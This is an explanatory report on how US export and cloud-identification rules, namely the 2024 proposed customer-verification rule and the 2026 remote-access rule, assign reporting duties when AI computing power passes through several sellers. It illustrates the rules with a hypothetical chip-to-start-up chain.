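# Who must report the users of AI computing power when it passes through several sellers

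## The firms between an AI chip and its user

Developers need computing power, or compute, to train and run AI models. Compute comes from specialised chips housed by the thousand in data centres, and many of its users do not own the chips. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), AI developers often rent compute because the buildings and hardware require a large upfront investment and cost less to run at scale.

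In a layered supply chain, several firms stand between an AI chip and its user. One firm may sell the chips, another house them, and a third rent out their computing power. Others may resell that rental, or run a model on the chips and charge for its output. The downstream user is whoever finally uses the computing power or a model that runs on it.

Governments increasingly want to know who uses AI computing power. When it passes through several sellers, every firm except the last can correctly say that the user is someone else's customer. The law therefore has to specify which firm must identify the user and which firm, if any, must tell the authorities.

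### What each firm sells

The first firm in the chain is the supplier of chips and servers, which sells hardware to data-centre operators and cloud companies. After the sale, the buyers control the machines. Export law is easiest to enforce at this stage because chips are physical goods that officials can count and stop at a border.

The data-centre owner supplies land, power, cooling and network connections. Some owners also own the servers inside, while others lease space and electricity to tenants who bring their own machines. A hosting provider is a firm that supplies the building, power, racks or servers on which another firm's computing service runs. Its tenants can have sub-tenants. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in a 2026 advisory, carried by Mondaq, that operators who only host their tenants' servers may have thought US export controls were of little concern to them, and that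 this may no longer be a safe view.

A cloud provider rents out computing power over a network. In the basic form, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer decides what to run on the provider's machines without receiving them. Lawyers call this remote access, as WilmerHale describes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, used to advise that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity because the provider ships nothing to the user.

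A reseller obtains compute from a cloud provider and sells access to its own customers. Those customers may never sign anything with the cloud provider. In that case, the provider's records show only one customer, the reseller, even though there may be dozens of users.

An API platform runs a model and lets buyers send requests to it through an application programming interface (API), a way for one program to call on another. Buyers send in a question or a document and get the model's output back, but they don't control the machine. Heim and colleagues count firms as compute providers only if their customers have enough freedom to decide how to use the hardware. They leave out services that offer only ready-made models, though they add that governments could extend similar oversight to those services if they wanted to.

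A model developer is a customer while it rents chips to train a model, and it becomes a seller when it offers access to the finished model, directly or through an API platform. Its buyers may be private individuals, or companies that extend the chain by building the model into a product for their own users.

Firms often fill several of these roles at once. Heim and colleagues point out that some AI companies manage their own data centres and that others have close partnerships with the largest cloud companies, as OpenAI has had with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. They describe Meta as supplying compute mainly to itself. A reporting duty that applies only to "customers" could miss a company that trains a model on its own machines, so Heim and colleagues would treat internal use like any other use.

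### Why governments want to know

Export control is the most pressing reason. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. Companies can get round these restrictions by renting computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened controls on China in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading chip importers, and new data centres there sold compute to Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the chips. The article infers the purpose from the pattern of trade, so it is better evidence for the direction of the shift than for its size. The bureau's own *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)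 states that the agency's latest rule aims to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. BIS fears uses including weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

A second concern, which predates the current race for AI chips, is cyber attacks launched from rented servers. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2021) wrote that foreign persons obtain accounts with US cloud providers, or offer them for resale, and then use the accounts for cyber attacks on US interests. An investigator who traces an attack to a rented server needs to know who rented it. Resale makes the renter harder to identify, because the name on the account may belong to a firm that had nothing to do with the attack.

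Governments also want to know who is training the most powerful models. Heim and colleagues argue that officials depend heavily on what AI companies choose to tell them, and that the companies have growing incentives to obscure their activities. Cloud providers are a second source of information because they already measure usage for billing, and one provider typically serves several AI developers. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that using providers this way reduces customers' confidentiality, and that governments may overreach and developers may move to countries with lighter rules.

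These purposes call for different facts. Export officials need to know where a customer's parent company is headquartered. Police need a name they can trace. Even a very small customer can matter to them, since an attacker may need only a few ordinary servers. Anyone who oversees large training runs wants to know how much compute a customer used and for what kind of work, and can ignore nearly all customers.

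The US has responded to these concerns with one rule in force and one proposal. The 2026 remote access rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for certain chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of compute to companies from restricted countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rule has been in force since 19 November 2026. The 2024 proposed cloud rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have made US cloud providers and their foreign resellers identify foreign customers and report some AI training. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as neither enacted nor finalised.

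### Four duties that "reporting" blurs

People often say that a cloud company should "report its users" when they mean any of four duties: identifying the user, recording the user's identity, sending that record to a government, or asking for permission before dealing with the user.

Know your customer, or KYC, means finding out who a customer is and keeping records of it. The idea comes from banking, where rules against money laundering require banks to identify their customers, verify their identities, keep records, and act when money looks illicit. Airlines do something similar with passengers. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described the 2024 proposal as extending to cloud companies a duty that other industries already have. Identifying a customer means getting a name, and verifying means checking that name against evidence. Basic KYC covers only the customer, meaning whoever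 holds the contract or account with the firm. A stricter version also covers the customer's owners. The beneficial owner is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the customer, and the ultimate parent is the company at the top of its corporate group.

Heim and colleagues stress that record keeping differs from reporting in who holds the information. They argue that in many cases a cloud provider should keep its records to itself and hand them over only when existing law requires it, for example under a warrant. For a very large training run, regulators might want the provider to report without being asked.

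Unlike the other duties, a licence requires the firm to apply and wait for the agency's approval before the deal can go ahead. The agency reviews the parties and the risk. The 2026 remote access rule contains examples of all four duties, which fall on different firms.

| Duty | What the firm does | When the government learns about the user | Example in the 2026 remote access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
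| Identify | Asks who the customer is and checks the answer | Only if another duty applies | A foreign data centre checks whether owners in restricted countries stand behind its customers |
| Keep records | Stores the results of the checks | When officials ask | A chip exporter obtains and keeps information about the data centre's checks |
| Report | Sends information unprompted | On a fixed date or after a set event | An exporter files monthly reports on certain shipments to five countries |
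| Seek a licence | Applies and waits | Before the deal | An exporter applies to BIS, or a data centre's owner or operator does so if the use of the chips later changes |

What the monthly reports must contain depends partly on the definition of "end user". National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the reports apply to shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil where the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The five-country rule exempts these shipments from needing a licence on condition that the exporter files the report. The exporter must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any additional end users, and must give the product, its computing power, the quantity and the date. In export law an end user is the person who receives and uses an item or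 its benefit. Officials most want the names of those who only rent time on the chips, but the report has to include them only if renters are end users in this sense.

### Why contracts are not enough

Firms could in principle handle all this by contract, but a contract binds only the firms that sign it. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data-centre owners to forbid use and resale for restricted countries in their contracts, and to reserve rights to audit, suspend and terminate. Without such clauses, a firm may struggle to cut anyone off. A cloud provider can audit its reseller, but it has no rights against the reseller's customers unless the reseller's contracts grant them, and it cannot easily tell whether the reseller enforces its own terms. The reseller has a commercial reason to keep its customer list private, since the cloud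 provider could approach the same customers directly. With each further sale, the original promise depends on the diligence of one more firm.

A customer can give its correct name and address without disclosing who controls it, and control can change after the contract begins. BIS therefore expects checks on a data centre's customers to cover indirect ownership, so that companies cannot get around the rule by spinning off a subsidiary.

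The 2026 remote access rule also puts pressure on chip suppliers that would prefer not to ask about their customers' customers. A supplier must collect this information, and a data centre's refusal to provide it counts as a warning sign. Unless the supplier resolves that sign before it ships, BIS presumes that it has "knowledge" of a forbidden use, which in US export law includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. A contract clause that requires the data centre to answer therefore helps protect the supplier, although it does not ensure that the answer is true.

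### One chain to test the rules on

In a hypothetical chain, a US supplier ships 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, a type made for AI data centres, to a site in Japan. A Japanese landlord owns the building, and a US cloud company owns and runs the servers. A Singapore reseller rents 400 of the chips from the cloud company on behalf of a Singapore start-up, which trains a model on them. The start-up's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. An API platform rents another 100 chips from the cloud company and sells the public access to a model.

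The US measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. The totals below use National Law Review's figure of roughly 36,000 TPP for one B200.

| Seller | Buyer | What the buyer gets | Chips | Aggregate TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
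| US supplier | US cloud company | Chips, delivered to Japan | 1,000 | 36 million |
| Japanese landlord | US cloud company | Space and power | – | – |
| US cloud company | Singapore reseller | Remote use of chips | 400 | 14.4 million |
| Singapore reseller | Singapore start-up | Remote use of chips | 400 | 14.4 million |
| US cloud company | API platform | Remote use of chips | 100 | 3.6 million |
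| API platform | The public | Answers from a model | – | – |

The 2026 remote access rule has a threshold of more than 12 million aggregate TPP, which 334 of these chips would exceed. The start-up's 400 chips are over the threshold, and the API platform's 100 are well under it. Four hundred chips is still modest by the standards of the largest developers. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 of clusters of thousands to tens of thousands. The start-up would matter to an official who enforces export controls, but an official who watches only the biggest training runs might never notice it.

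The rules also depend on where the chips are. Japan is not a restricted country, nor is it one of the five countries that BIS identified as having a high risk of diversion. Singapore is one of the five, but the chips never enter it. If they had stayed in a data centre in the United States, there would have been no export, and the 2026 rule, as National Law Review reads it, would not cover their use.

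Suppose an official asks each firm who uses the chips. The supplier and the landlord both name the cloud company, which is the landlord's tenant. The cloud company names the reseller and the API platform. The reseller names a company registered in Singapore. The API platform has only a list of account names for people with no direct access to the chips. Every answer is accurate, but none includes the Chinese parent. Even a supplier that asks about its customer's customers would learn only about the reseller, not the start-up that buys from it.

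Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) states that a firm must now establish both who the contractual customer is and who ultimately benefits from the computing. The law can choose between them using tests based on the account holder, the end user, the agent or principal, the operator of the machines, or the provider of a model service, and each test can identify a different firm.

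## The account-holder test in the proposed US cloud rule

A government can require each seller to identify the buyer that holds an account with it. BIS based its 2024 proposed cloud rule on this principle but has never put the rule into force, so no firm has to comply with it.

### Who counts as a provider, a reseller or a customer

According to the text that AGORA reproduces, the proposed rule defines an infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) product as one that gives the buyer processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources, and lets the buyer run software that the seller has not fixed in advance. The buyer need not control the hardware. The definition includes free trials, virtual servers that share one physical machine, and "bare-metal" servers that a single customer rents whole. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the definition expansive and expected it to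 cover content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to their readers, and proxy services, which relay traffic. It does not cover domain-name registration, because a registrar supplies no computing resource.

An IaaS product is a US product if a US person owns it or if someone operates it on US territory. A US IaaS provider is any US person that offers an IaaS product. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches, so a US cloud company's Tokyo branch is a US provider.

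A US cloud company's Japanese subsidiary would not count as a US provider. Commenters argued in 2021 that covering foreign subsidiaries would go beyond the president's order, and BIS agreed to leave them out of the definition. The rule's reach would therefore depend heavily on how a cloud group is structured. If the subsidiary rents machines from its US parent to resell, it appears to be a foreign reseller, which the parent must supervise. If it owns machines outside the United States, the proposal seems not to cover them or the subsidiary, because neither the product nor the seller is American.

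An account is a formal business relationship for supplying IaaS products, with a record of the transactions. A customer is anyone who contracts with an IaaS provider to create or maintain an account. A foreign reseller is a foreign person who opens an account in order to supply IaaS products, in whole or in part, to someone else. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer, or owns or controls at least 25 percent of it.

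These definitions tie each duty to a contract, regardless of who actually runs software on the machines. BIS went beyond the contract in only two ways. A provider must also identify the customer's beneficial owners and make sure that a foreign reseller identifies its own customers.

### What a provider would have to do

Each US provider would first write a customer identification program (CIP), which sets out how it collects, checks and stores information about customers. BIS would let each provider design its own program, as long as it suits the firm's size, products and risks and meets minimum requirements.

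The provider would then find out whether a prospective customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. If they are, the rest of the rule falls away for that account, although the provider must use reasonable diligence with anyone who claims to be American. From a foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner, the text in AGORA requires at least the following before the account opens:

- name, including any other names under which a business trades
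- address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
- for a company, the country whose law governs it and the names of its beneficial owners
- means and source of payment
- e-mail address and telephone number
- the IP addresses (numbers that identify internet connections) from which anyone reaches or administers the account, with the date and time of each access

The provider could gather the last item only once the account was running, whatever the text says about timing. BIS left out passport and other national identity numbers because, after hearing from the public, it judged that checking them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary for verifying identity.

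The provider would then check the information, using documents, other methods or both, until it reasonably believed it knew who the customer was. Its program would have to state when it would refuse an account, allow restricted or monitored use while checks continued, or close an account after checks failed. Customers would have to tell the provider when they added beneficial owners, and the provider would recheck their details from time to time. It would keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. BIS chose that period so that investigators could still obtain the records if suspicion arose later.

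In an annual certification to Commerce, the provider would describe its methods for verifying customers and for detecting malicious activity and large training runs. It would also state how many customers it has, list its foreign resellers, and report how many foreign account holders it has failed to verify and when it will cut them off. The certification would not have to list the customers themselves. An official who wants a name would still have to ask for it, and BIS said one purpose of the records was to make law-enforcement requests easier. Commerce could also demand a copy of the program within ten calendar days, assess the provider's compliance and request an audit.

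### What a provider would have to make its foreign resellers do

BIS addressed the reseller provisions to the US provider, the firm most clearly under its jurisdiction. The provider would notify Commerce before supplying a new foreign reseller. It would also have to ensure that the reseller keeps a written program that meets the same requirements for minimum information, verification and records. Every year it would collect and file details of each reseller's program, and it would have ten calendar days to hand over a reseller's program on request.

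A provider must take steps to close a reseller's account, and report any malicious activity it has found, if it receives evidence that the reseller has no working program or is making no good-faith effort to prevent malicious use. It must end the relationship within 30 calendar days if it knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem, or if continuing would otherwise increase the risk of misuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanatory preamble is harsher on resellers with late or sloppy programs. It requires the provider to end the relationship within 30 days on the evidence alone, and it doesn't mention a chance to fix the problem.

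The proposed rule is also inconsistent about changes of ownership. One provision requires foreign resellers to recheck customers periodically, while two others require only verification and record keeping. Without rechecks, a reseller could verify a customer at signup and never learn that a new owner had taken over.

Continuing to deal with a reseller that has no proper program would be a violation. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. Wilful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The Secretary of Commerce could also bar or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for persons in a country where significant numbers of people offer US cloud products that attackers use.

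### A training report on its way to Commerce

Training reports are the main way the government would learn a customer's name without requesting it. They would cover any transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that results or could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. BIS planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them as the technology changed.

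BIS gave examples, which AGORA reproduces. A foreign company's agreement to train such a model on a US provider's machines triggers a report. So does a US company's investment in a foreign developer, if part of the investment is in cloud credits and the investor has reason to believe that the developer will use them for such training. A transaction can also become reportable midway, if changes in training give the provider reason to believe that the model will meet the conditions.

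The duty depends on "knowledge", a term BIS borrowed with small changes from its export rules. Officials may infer knowledge when a firm consciously disregards facts or wilfully avoids them, so a reseller can't avoid the duty by refusing to look at obvious signs. If there are no such signs, the reseller probably has no duty, although the preamble's discussion of penalties refers to transactions that a provider "knows or should know" about, which seems broader.

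If the foreign developer buys directly from a US provider, the provider must report within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of gaining knowledge of it. If the developer buys from a foreign reseller, the reseller must report to the US provider by the same deadline, and the provider must pass the report to Commerce within 30 calendar days of the transaction.

These deadlines conflict when a reseller learns late that a run was reportable. If it discovers on day 40 that a customer's run was reportable from the start, it has until day 55 to tell the provider, but the provider's own deadline passed on day 30. BIS would have needed to fix this in a final rule, perhaps by counting the provider's deadline from the day it receives the reseller's report.

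The report would name the foreign customer and its ultimate beneficial owner, and repeat the address, payment and access details from the identification stage. It would also give the estimated number of computing operations, the expected start and finish dates, and the type of chip. It would describe the developer's security practices, including how the developer protects the finished model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), and any related security breaches in the past four years. Commerce could ask follow-up questions, which the provider would have 15 calendar days to answer.

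If a reseller failed to submit a training report, the provider would have to notify it and ask for written proof of compliance. If the failure continued, the provider would suspend supply until the reseller gave adequate assurances. For missing identity checks, BIS proposed termination in serious cases.

### The invented chain under this test

In the hypothetical chain, a Singapore reseller rents chips in Japan from a US cloud company for a start-up whose parent company is Chinese. The chips' location does not change the result, because a US person owns the product.

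| Firm | Position under the 2024 proposal | Whom it would have to identify |
|---|---|---|
| US chip supplier | Sells hardware, which is not an IaaS product | Nobody |
| Japanese landlord | Sells space and power | Nobody |
| US cloud company | US IaaS provider | The reseller and its beneficial owners; the API platform too, if the platform or any beneficial owner is foreign |
| Singapore reseller | Foreign reseller | The start-up and its beneficial owners |
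| API platform | Customer of the cloud company | Nobody, unless selling access to a model counts as selling IaaS |

The test would identify the start-up, which does not appear in the cloud company's own records. It may not identify the Chinese parent, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined a beneficial owner as an individual and the parent is a company. If one founder owns at least a quarter of the parent, the reseller would probably have to record that person's name and address. If the parent has thousands of small shareholders, the reseller would have to work out who exercises "substantial control", a phrase BIS left undefined and invited comment on. The minimum list does not include the ultimate parent's headquarters, which fits a proposal aimed mainly at cyber attackers.

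The start-up's name would also stay in Singapore, in the reseller's customer records. The cloud company would hold a description of the reseller's procedures, and Commerce would see the reseller's name on a list. A training report would disclose the start-up's name, but the start-up is too small to trigger one under the only threshold the government ever set. Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order behind the reporting duty, set that threshold for use until Commerce chose its own. The threshold was more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. At their peak, the start-up's 400 B200 chips perform about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ eight-bit operations per second, less than a fiftieth of the required speed. At that rate, they would need about 21 months to reach 10²⁶ operations.

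### Where the account does not lead to the user

If the reseller is in Texas instead of Singapore, the duties pass to the reseller. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats a US reseller as a provider in its own right, with its own program, certification and training reports, though the reseller may adopt its supplier's program if the supplier agrees. This closes an obvious gap if Commerce knows who the US resellers are, but BIS's estimate of the number of affected firms suggests that it did not. The low figure, about 25 providers, assumes that there are no domestic resellers. The high figure, 1,837, includes every telecommunications reseller in the census data, although BIS conceded that most of them probably do not resell cloud services.

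Suppose the Singapore reseller sells to a second reseller in Malaysia, which sells to the start-up. The rule text's definition covers any foreign person who opens an IaaS account in order to resell, and does not specify which company the account must be with. On that wording, the Malaysian firm is also a foreign reseller, and the US cloud company must ensure that the Malaysian firm has a program, even though the two have no contract. In the preamble, however, BIS describes a foreign reseller as someone with an account at a US provider. On that narrower reading, the Singapore firm identifies the Malaysian firm and its owners, and nobody has to identify the start-up. The wider reading has some support in the text, which applies to providers that "contract with, enable, or otherwise allow" foreign resale. But a provider would find it hard to police a firm it might learn of only from a reseller.

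Exemptions create another gap because they would cover the identification duties but not training reports. Commerce could exempt a provider, a type of account or a particular foreign reseller if the firm runs an approved program to deter abuse. Under such a program, the firm would look for warning signs in how people open and use accounts, respond to them, and oversee resale. Commerce would also consider whether the firm cooperates with law enforcement and shares analysis with other providers. An exempt provider could thus owe Commerce a report that includes names, addresses and beneficial owners it had never had to collect.

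Some users never open an account. An engineer may work through an employer's account, and a criminal may buy someone else's login. People who send questions to an API platform have no contract with the cloud company underneath it. A US company might also open an account and let a foreign company run its software there. The proposed rule exempts an account that a US person opens "for use by that U.S. person", so an account opened this way should not qualify. But the provider would have to notice the foreign use, and access records would help only if someone examined them. In 2021, some commenters told Commerce that skilled attackers would evade identity checks.

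### Why BIS included resellers, and the objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued for including resellers because investigators need records of who rented a server. Attackers rent servers for a short time, then move to new ones before investigators catch up. BIS argued that a court order served on the US provider doesn't identify the user when the seller is a foreign reseller that may not track identity. Requiring resellers to keep records would give investigators records to request. The requirement would not make a foreign reseller answer a US court, so BIS relied on the reseller's need for continued supply.

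BIS was less sure how the arrangement would work in practice. It asked whether resellers already collect identifying information, how hard it would be for providers to obtain it, and what contractual problems providers would face in dropping a reseller. It also expected to give providers up to a year to bring their resellers into compliance.

Of the 21 comments on the 2021 notice, many favoured record keeping across a wide range of services, and most warned of costs. Commenters reported that providers had no common standard for what customer data to collect, though most normally asked for an e-mail address and a payment method. An association of internet infrastructure companies, i2Coalition (2024), objected to the later proposal because its definition of a US provider ignored who in the market has access to customer information. This is a serious objection wherever firms resell, since the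 company with the legal duty may be two contracts away from whoever has that information. BIS would have each reseller do the checking, but this works only as far down the chain of resellers as the duty applies.

The association also said the standards for a risk-based program were not detailed enough, and wanted Commerce to develop industry-vetted abuse-prevention programs first. ITIF, a Washington technology-policy think tank, questioned whether the rule was needed at all in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). It argued that the government had published no clear evidence of how identification would stop misuse, and that the proposal could make foreign buyers distrust US clouds. Commenters in 2021 had similarly warned that the restrictions on particular countries and persons might lead foreign customers to move to foreign providers. BIS has not answered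 the 2024 comments in a final rule.

### Legal basis and fate

The proposal rests on a national emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity, and on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions during such an emergency. President Trump's Executive Order 13984, reported to Congress on 19 January 2021 (White House, 2021), extended the emergency to cover rented cloud infrastructure. It told Commerce to propose rules for verifying foreign account holders, including any "lessee or sub-lessee". President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, on AI, added to that order under the same emergency (White House, *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate*, 2023).

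Executive Order 13984 is the basis for the proposal's requirement to identify direct customers, its exemptions, and its power to restrict particular countries and persons. Executive Order 14110 is the basis for the training reports and the duty to make foreign resellers verify their customers.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the provisions that reach past the first account. BIS might try to base the reseller duty on the reference to sub-lessees in Executive Order 13984 instead, but that order contains nothing comparable on AI training, and a new order would be the safer basis. Executive Order 13984 was still in force on 16 January 2025, when the White House's *Message to the Congress on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation* (2025) listed it among the amendments to the emergency.

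The Department of Commerce (2024) issued the rule as a proposal, with comments due by 29 April 2024. According to *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* (2024), a client briefing by the law firm Steptoe, such a notice imposes no requirements by itself. A final version would appear in the Code of Federal Regulations. BIS planned to put it in subpart D of Commerce's technology supply-chain regulations, which it has since renumbered. The government's online edition of the code, in its 17 July 2026 copy of *ICTS Supply Chain* (eCFR, 2025), has a rule on connected vehicles there, and its full contents list shows no cloud identification rule anywhere in those regulations.

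BIS had therefore not finalised the proposal by mid-July 2026. The remote access rule of November 2026 does not appear to have revived it either. That rule rescinded another Biden-era measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, but National Law Review's list of its changes does not mention the cloud proposal.

The proposal is most likely still pending, though without the order that supported its reseller and AI provisions. It is harder to establish whether BIS has formally withdrawn it, because the code contains only final rules and would not show a withdrawal. Commerce would record one in the Federal Register and in its regulatory agenda, under the identifier 0694-AJ35. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an independent tracker's entry, gives the current status as "processing consultation" and dates that stage to 29 April 2024, the day comments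 closed. It lists no later stage.

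## The end-user test in the US rule on remote access to chips

Whether the 2026 remote access rule applies depends on who receives the computing power, regardless of who holds the account. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which binds firms immediately while the agency collects comments. A firm that ships advanced chips abroad, or holds them there, may need a licence if a company from a restricted country rents them, even through a reseller based elsewhere.

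The official text replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI), in line with a presidential order. The new name does not widen the range of controlled chips. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) confirms that BIS did not change their technical definitions.

### What BIS used to advise about renting

Before the rule, firms needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a restricted country. They also needed one for shipments to about 40 countries, whoever the buyer was, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

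BIS advised in a January 2009 opinion that selling computing capacity fell outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which it enforces, and reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that letting a foreign customer run software on a US server was not an export, provided that the customer could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

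In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which barred exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries without a licence if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. National Law Review notes that BIS did not expressly say whether a chip is "for" a company that only rents it. Firms that read the 2023 wording alongside the older advice could reasonably conclude that it is not.

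In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for worldwide chip licensing. In guidance that month, it told exporters to look closely at data centres with more than 10 megawatts of power. It also warned that chips could need a licence if the exporter knew that a cloud provider would use them to train a model for a company from a restricted country, and that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Exporters therefore had to consider the model's purpose, which a chip seller can rarely find out. The 2026 rule has no condition about the model's purpose.

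### When a shipment needs a licence

The new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a licence when all of the following are true:

- A firm exports covered chips or servers, moves them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country.
- The firm has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre.
- The data centre is providing, or will provide, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP.
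- That access goes "to or for" a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in a restricted country.

The EAR's license exceptions, which let firms make some controlled shipments without applying for a license, are not available here. BIS reviews each application case by case.

The rule can also cover chips made abroad. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept its foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to certain chips that foreign factories make with US technology. A firm cannot avoid the licence by building controlled chips into a foreign server either. US export law normally disregards small amounts of US content in a foreign-made product (the de minimis provisions), but BIS excluded this control from that exemption.

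National Law Review estimated how much hardware it takes to cross the threshold:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X chip | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack (72 B200 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold. However, the older figure counted chips shipped to a customer, while the new one counts access that a data centre provides.

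TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long a customer uses the chips. On the face of the definition, a Chinese company that rents 400 B200 chips for a weekend crosses the threshold, while one that rents 300 for a year does not, although it gets far more computing done.

BIS counts access at one data centre or across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system, even if the link between them is only digital. If a Chinese company rents 200 B200 chips in Tokyo and 200 in Osaka, and the operator runs the two sites as one system, the total is 14.4 million TPP. If the sites share nothing, each provides 7.2 million TPP and neither crosses the threshold. Morrison Foerster therefore advises operators with several sites to consider keeping machines that serve customers from restricted countries separate from the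 rest.

It is less clear whether the access of unrelated customers should be added together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's preamble refers to computing power provided to or for "an entity", while WilmerHale describes the calculation as covering the access that "companies" within the rule's scope receive. Suppose a data centre rents 200 B200 chips to each of two unconnected Chinese firms. Each firm has 7.2 million TPP, which needs no licence if they are counted separately, but their combined 14.4 million exceeds the threshold. A cautious operator would add them up, since the threshold limits what the data centre provides.

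### Companies behind the direct customer

The words "to or for" let BIS look beyond whoever signs the contract. The control covers indirect access, including access through an intermediary, according to the National Law Review. Katten describes this as a look-through, in which the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for companies from restricted countries.

For example, a French developer might rent 400 B200 chips in Norway to train a model that a Chinese bank has commissioned. Even if no one at the bank logs in to the machines and the developer has no Chinese owners, the computing is still "for" the bank, so the data centre would be providing restricted access.

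The law firms describe the limits of this provision differently. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is necessary when remote access is used to train or supply models that are provided to companies from restricted countries. Read literally, this could include a developer that trains a model for the general market and later sells it to a Chinese customer among many others. Katten's description fits commissioned work better. The outcome depends on what it means to act "for" another company, which is also the central issue in agency law.

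A company's headquarters can be as hard to identify as the end user. Jones Day describes the restricted users as including companies that persons in those countries own or control. BIS's preamble is narrower and mentions only where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, though BIS expects data centres to look at ownership when they check their customers. Suppose a founder living in Beijing owns a holding company that has moved its headquarters to Singapore. The checks should reveal the founder, but under the preamble's wording the holding company is restricted only if its headquarters are really still in China. The supplier would have to look into where the group's managers work before treating the sale as safe.

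### How responsibility passes from the supplier to the data centre

At the time of sale, the supplier is responsible, and BIS expects it to collect the results of the data centre's own KYC checks. The presumption of knowledge that follows a refusal also applies when the data centre cannot provide the facts, for example because it never collected ownership details or its customers' contracts forbid it to share them. Unless the supplier can resolve the doubt with reliable information from elsewhere, it has to apply for a licence or give up the sale.

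The prohibition reaches further down the chain of sellers than the checks do. A licence may be necessary because of a user several contracts away, but BIS asks who owns the data centre's customers. If a customer is a reseller, a truthful answer about its owners leaves out its clients. The supplier could still have knowledge from other sources, such as a contract or a press report linking the reseller to a Chinese group. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may need to find out about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts for computing capacity may not entitle them to the information.

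A supplier that ships without a licence must also give the recipient notice, under section 744.24(e), that any later change to a restricted use will need permission from BIS and that the recipient must follow the agency's KYC guidance. The recipient then cannot easily claim that it thought the supplier had taken care of these requirements.

After delivery, responsibility shifts to whoever holds the chips. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chips stay in the same rack. The data centre's owner or operator, or any "other party making the transfer", must then obtain a licence. According to WilmerHale, this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and there is no exception for data centres run by US-headquartered companies. When several firms share a building, it can take some work to establish which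 of them holds the chips.

Any covered item going to a data centre that already "is providing" access above the threshold also needs a licence. A supplier that learns of the arrangement can therefore no longer ship chips there without one, including chips meant for different customers. This gives the data centre a commercial reason to watch its tenants and renters, even if it doubts that BIS could enforce a penalty abroad.

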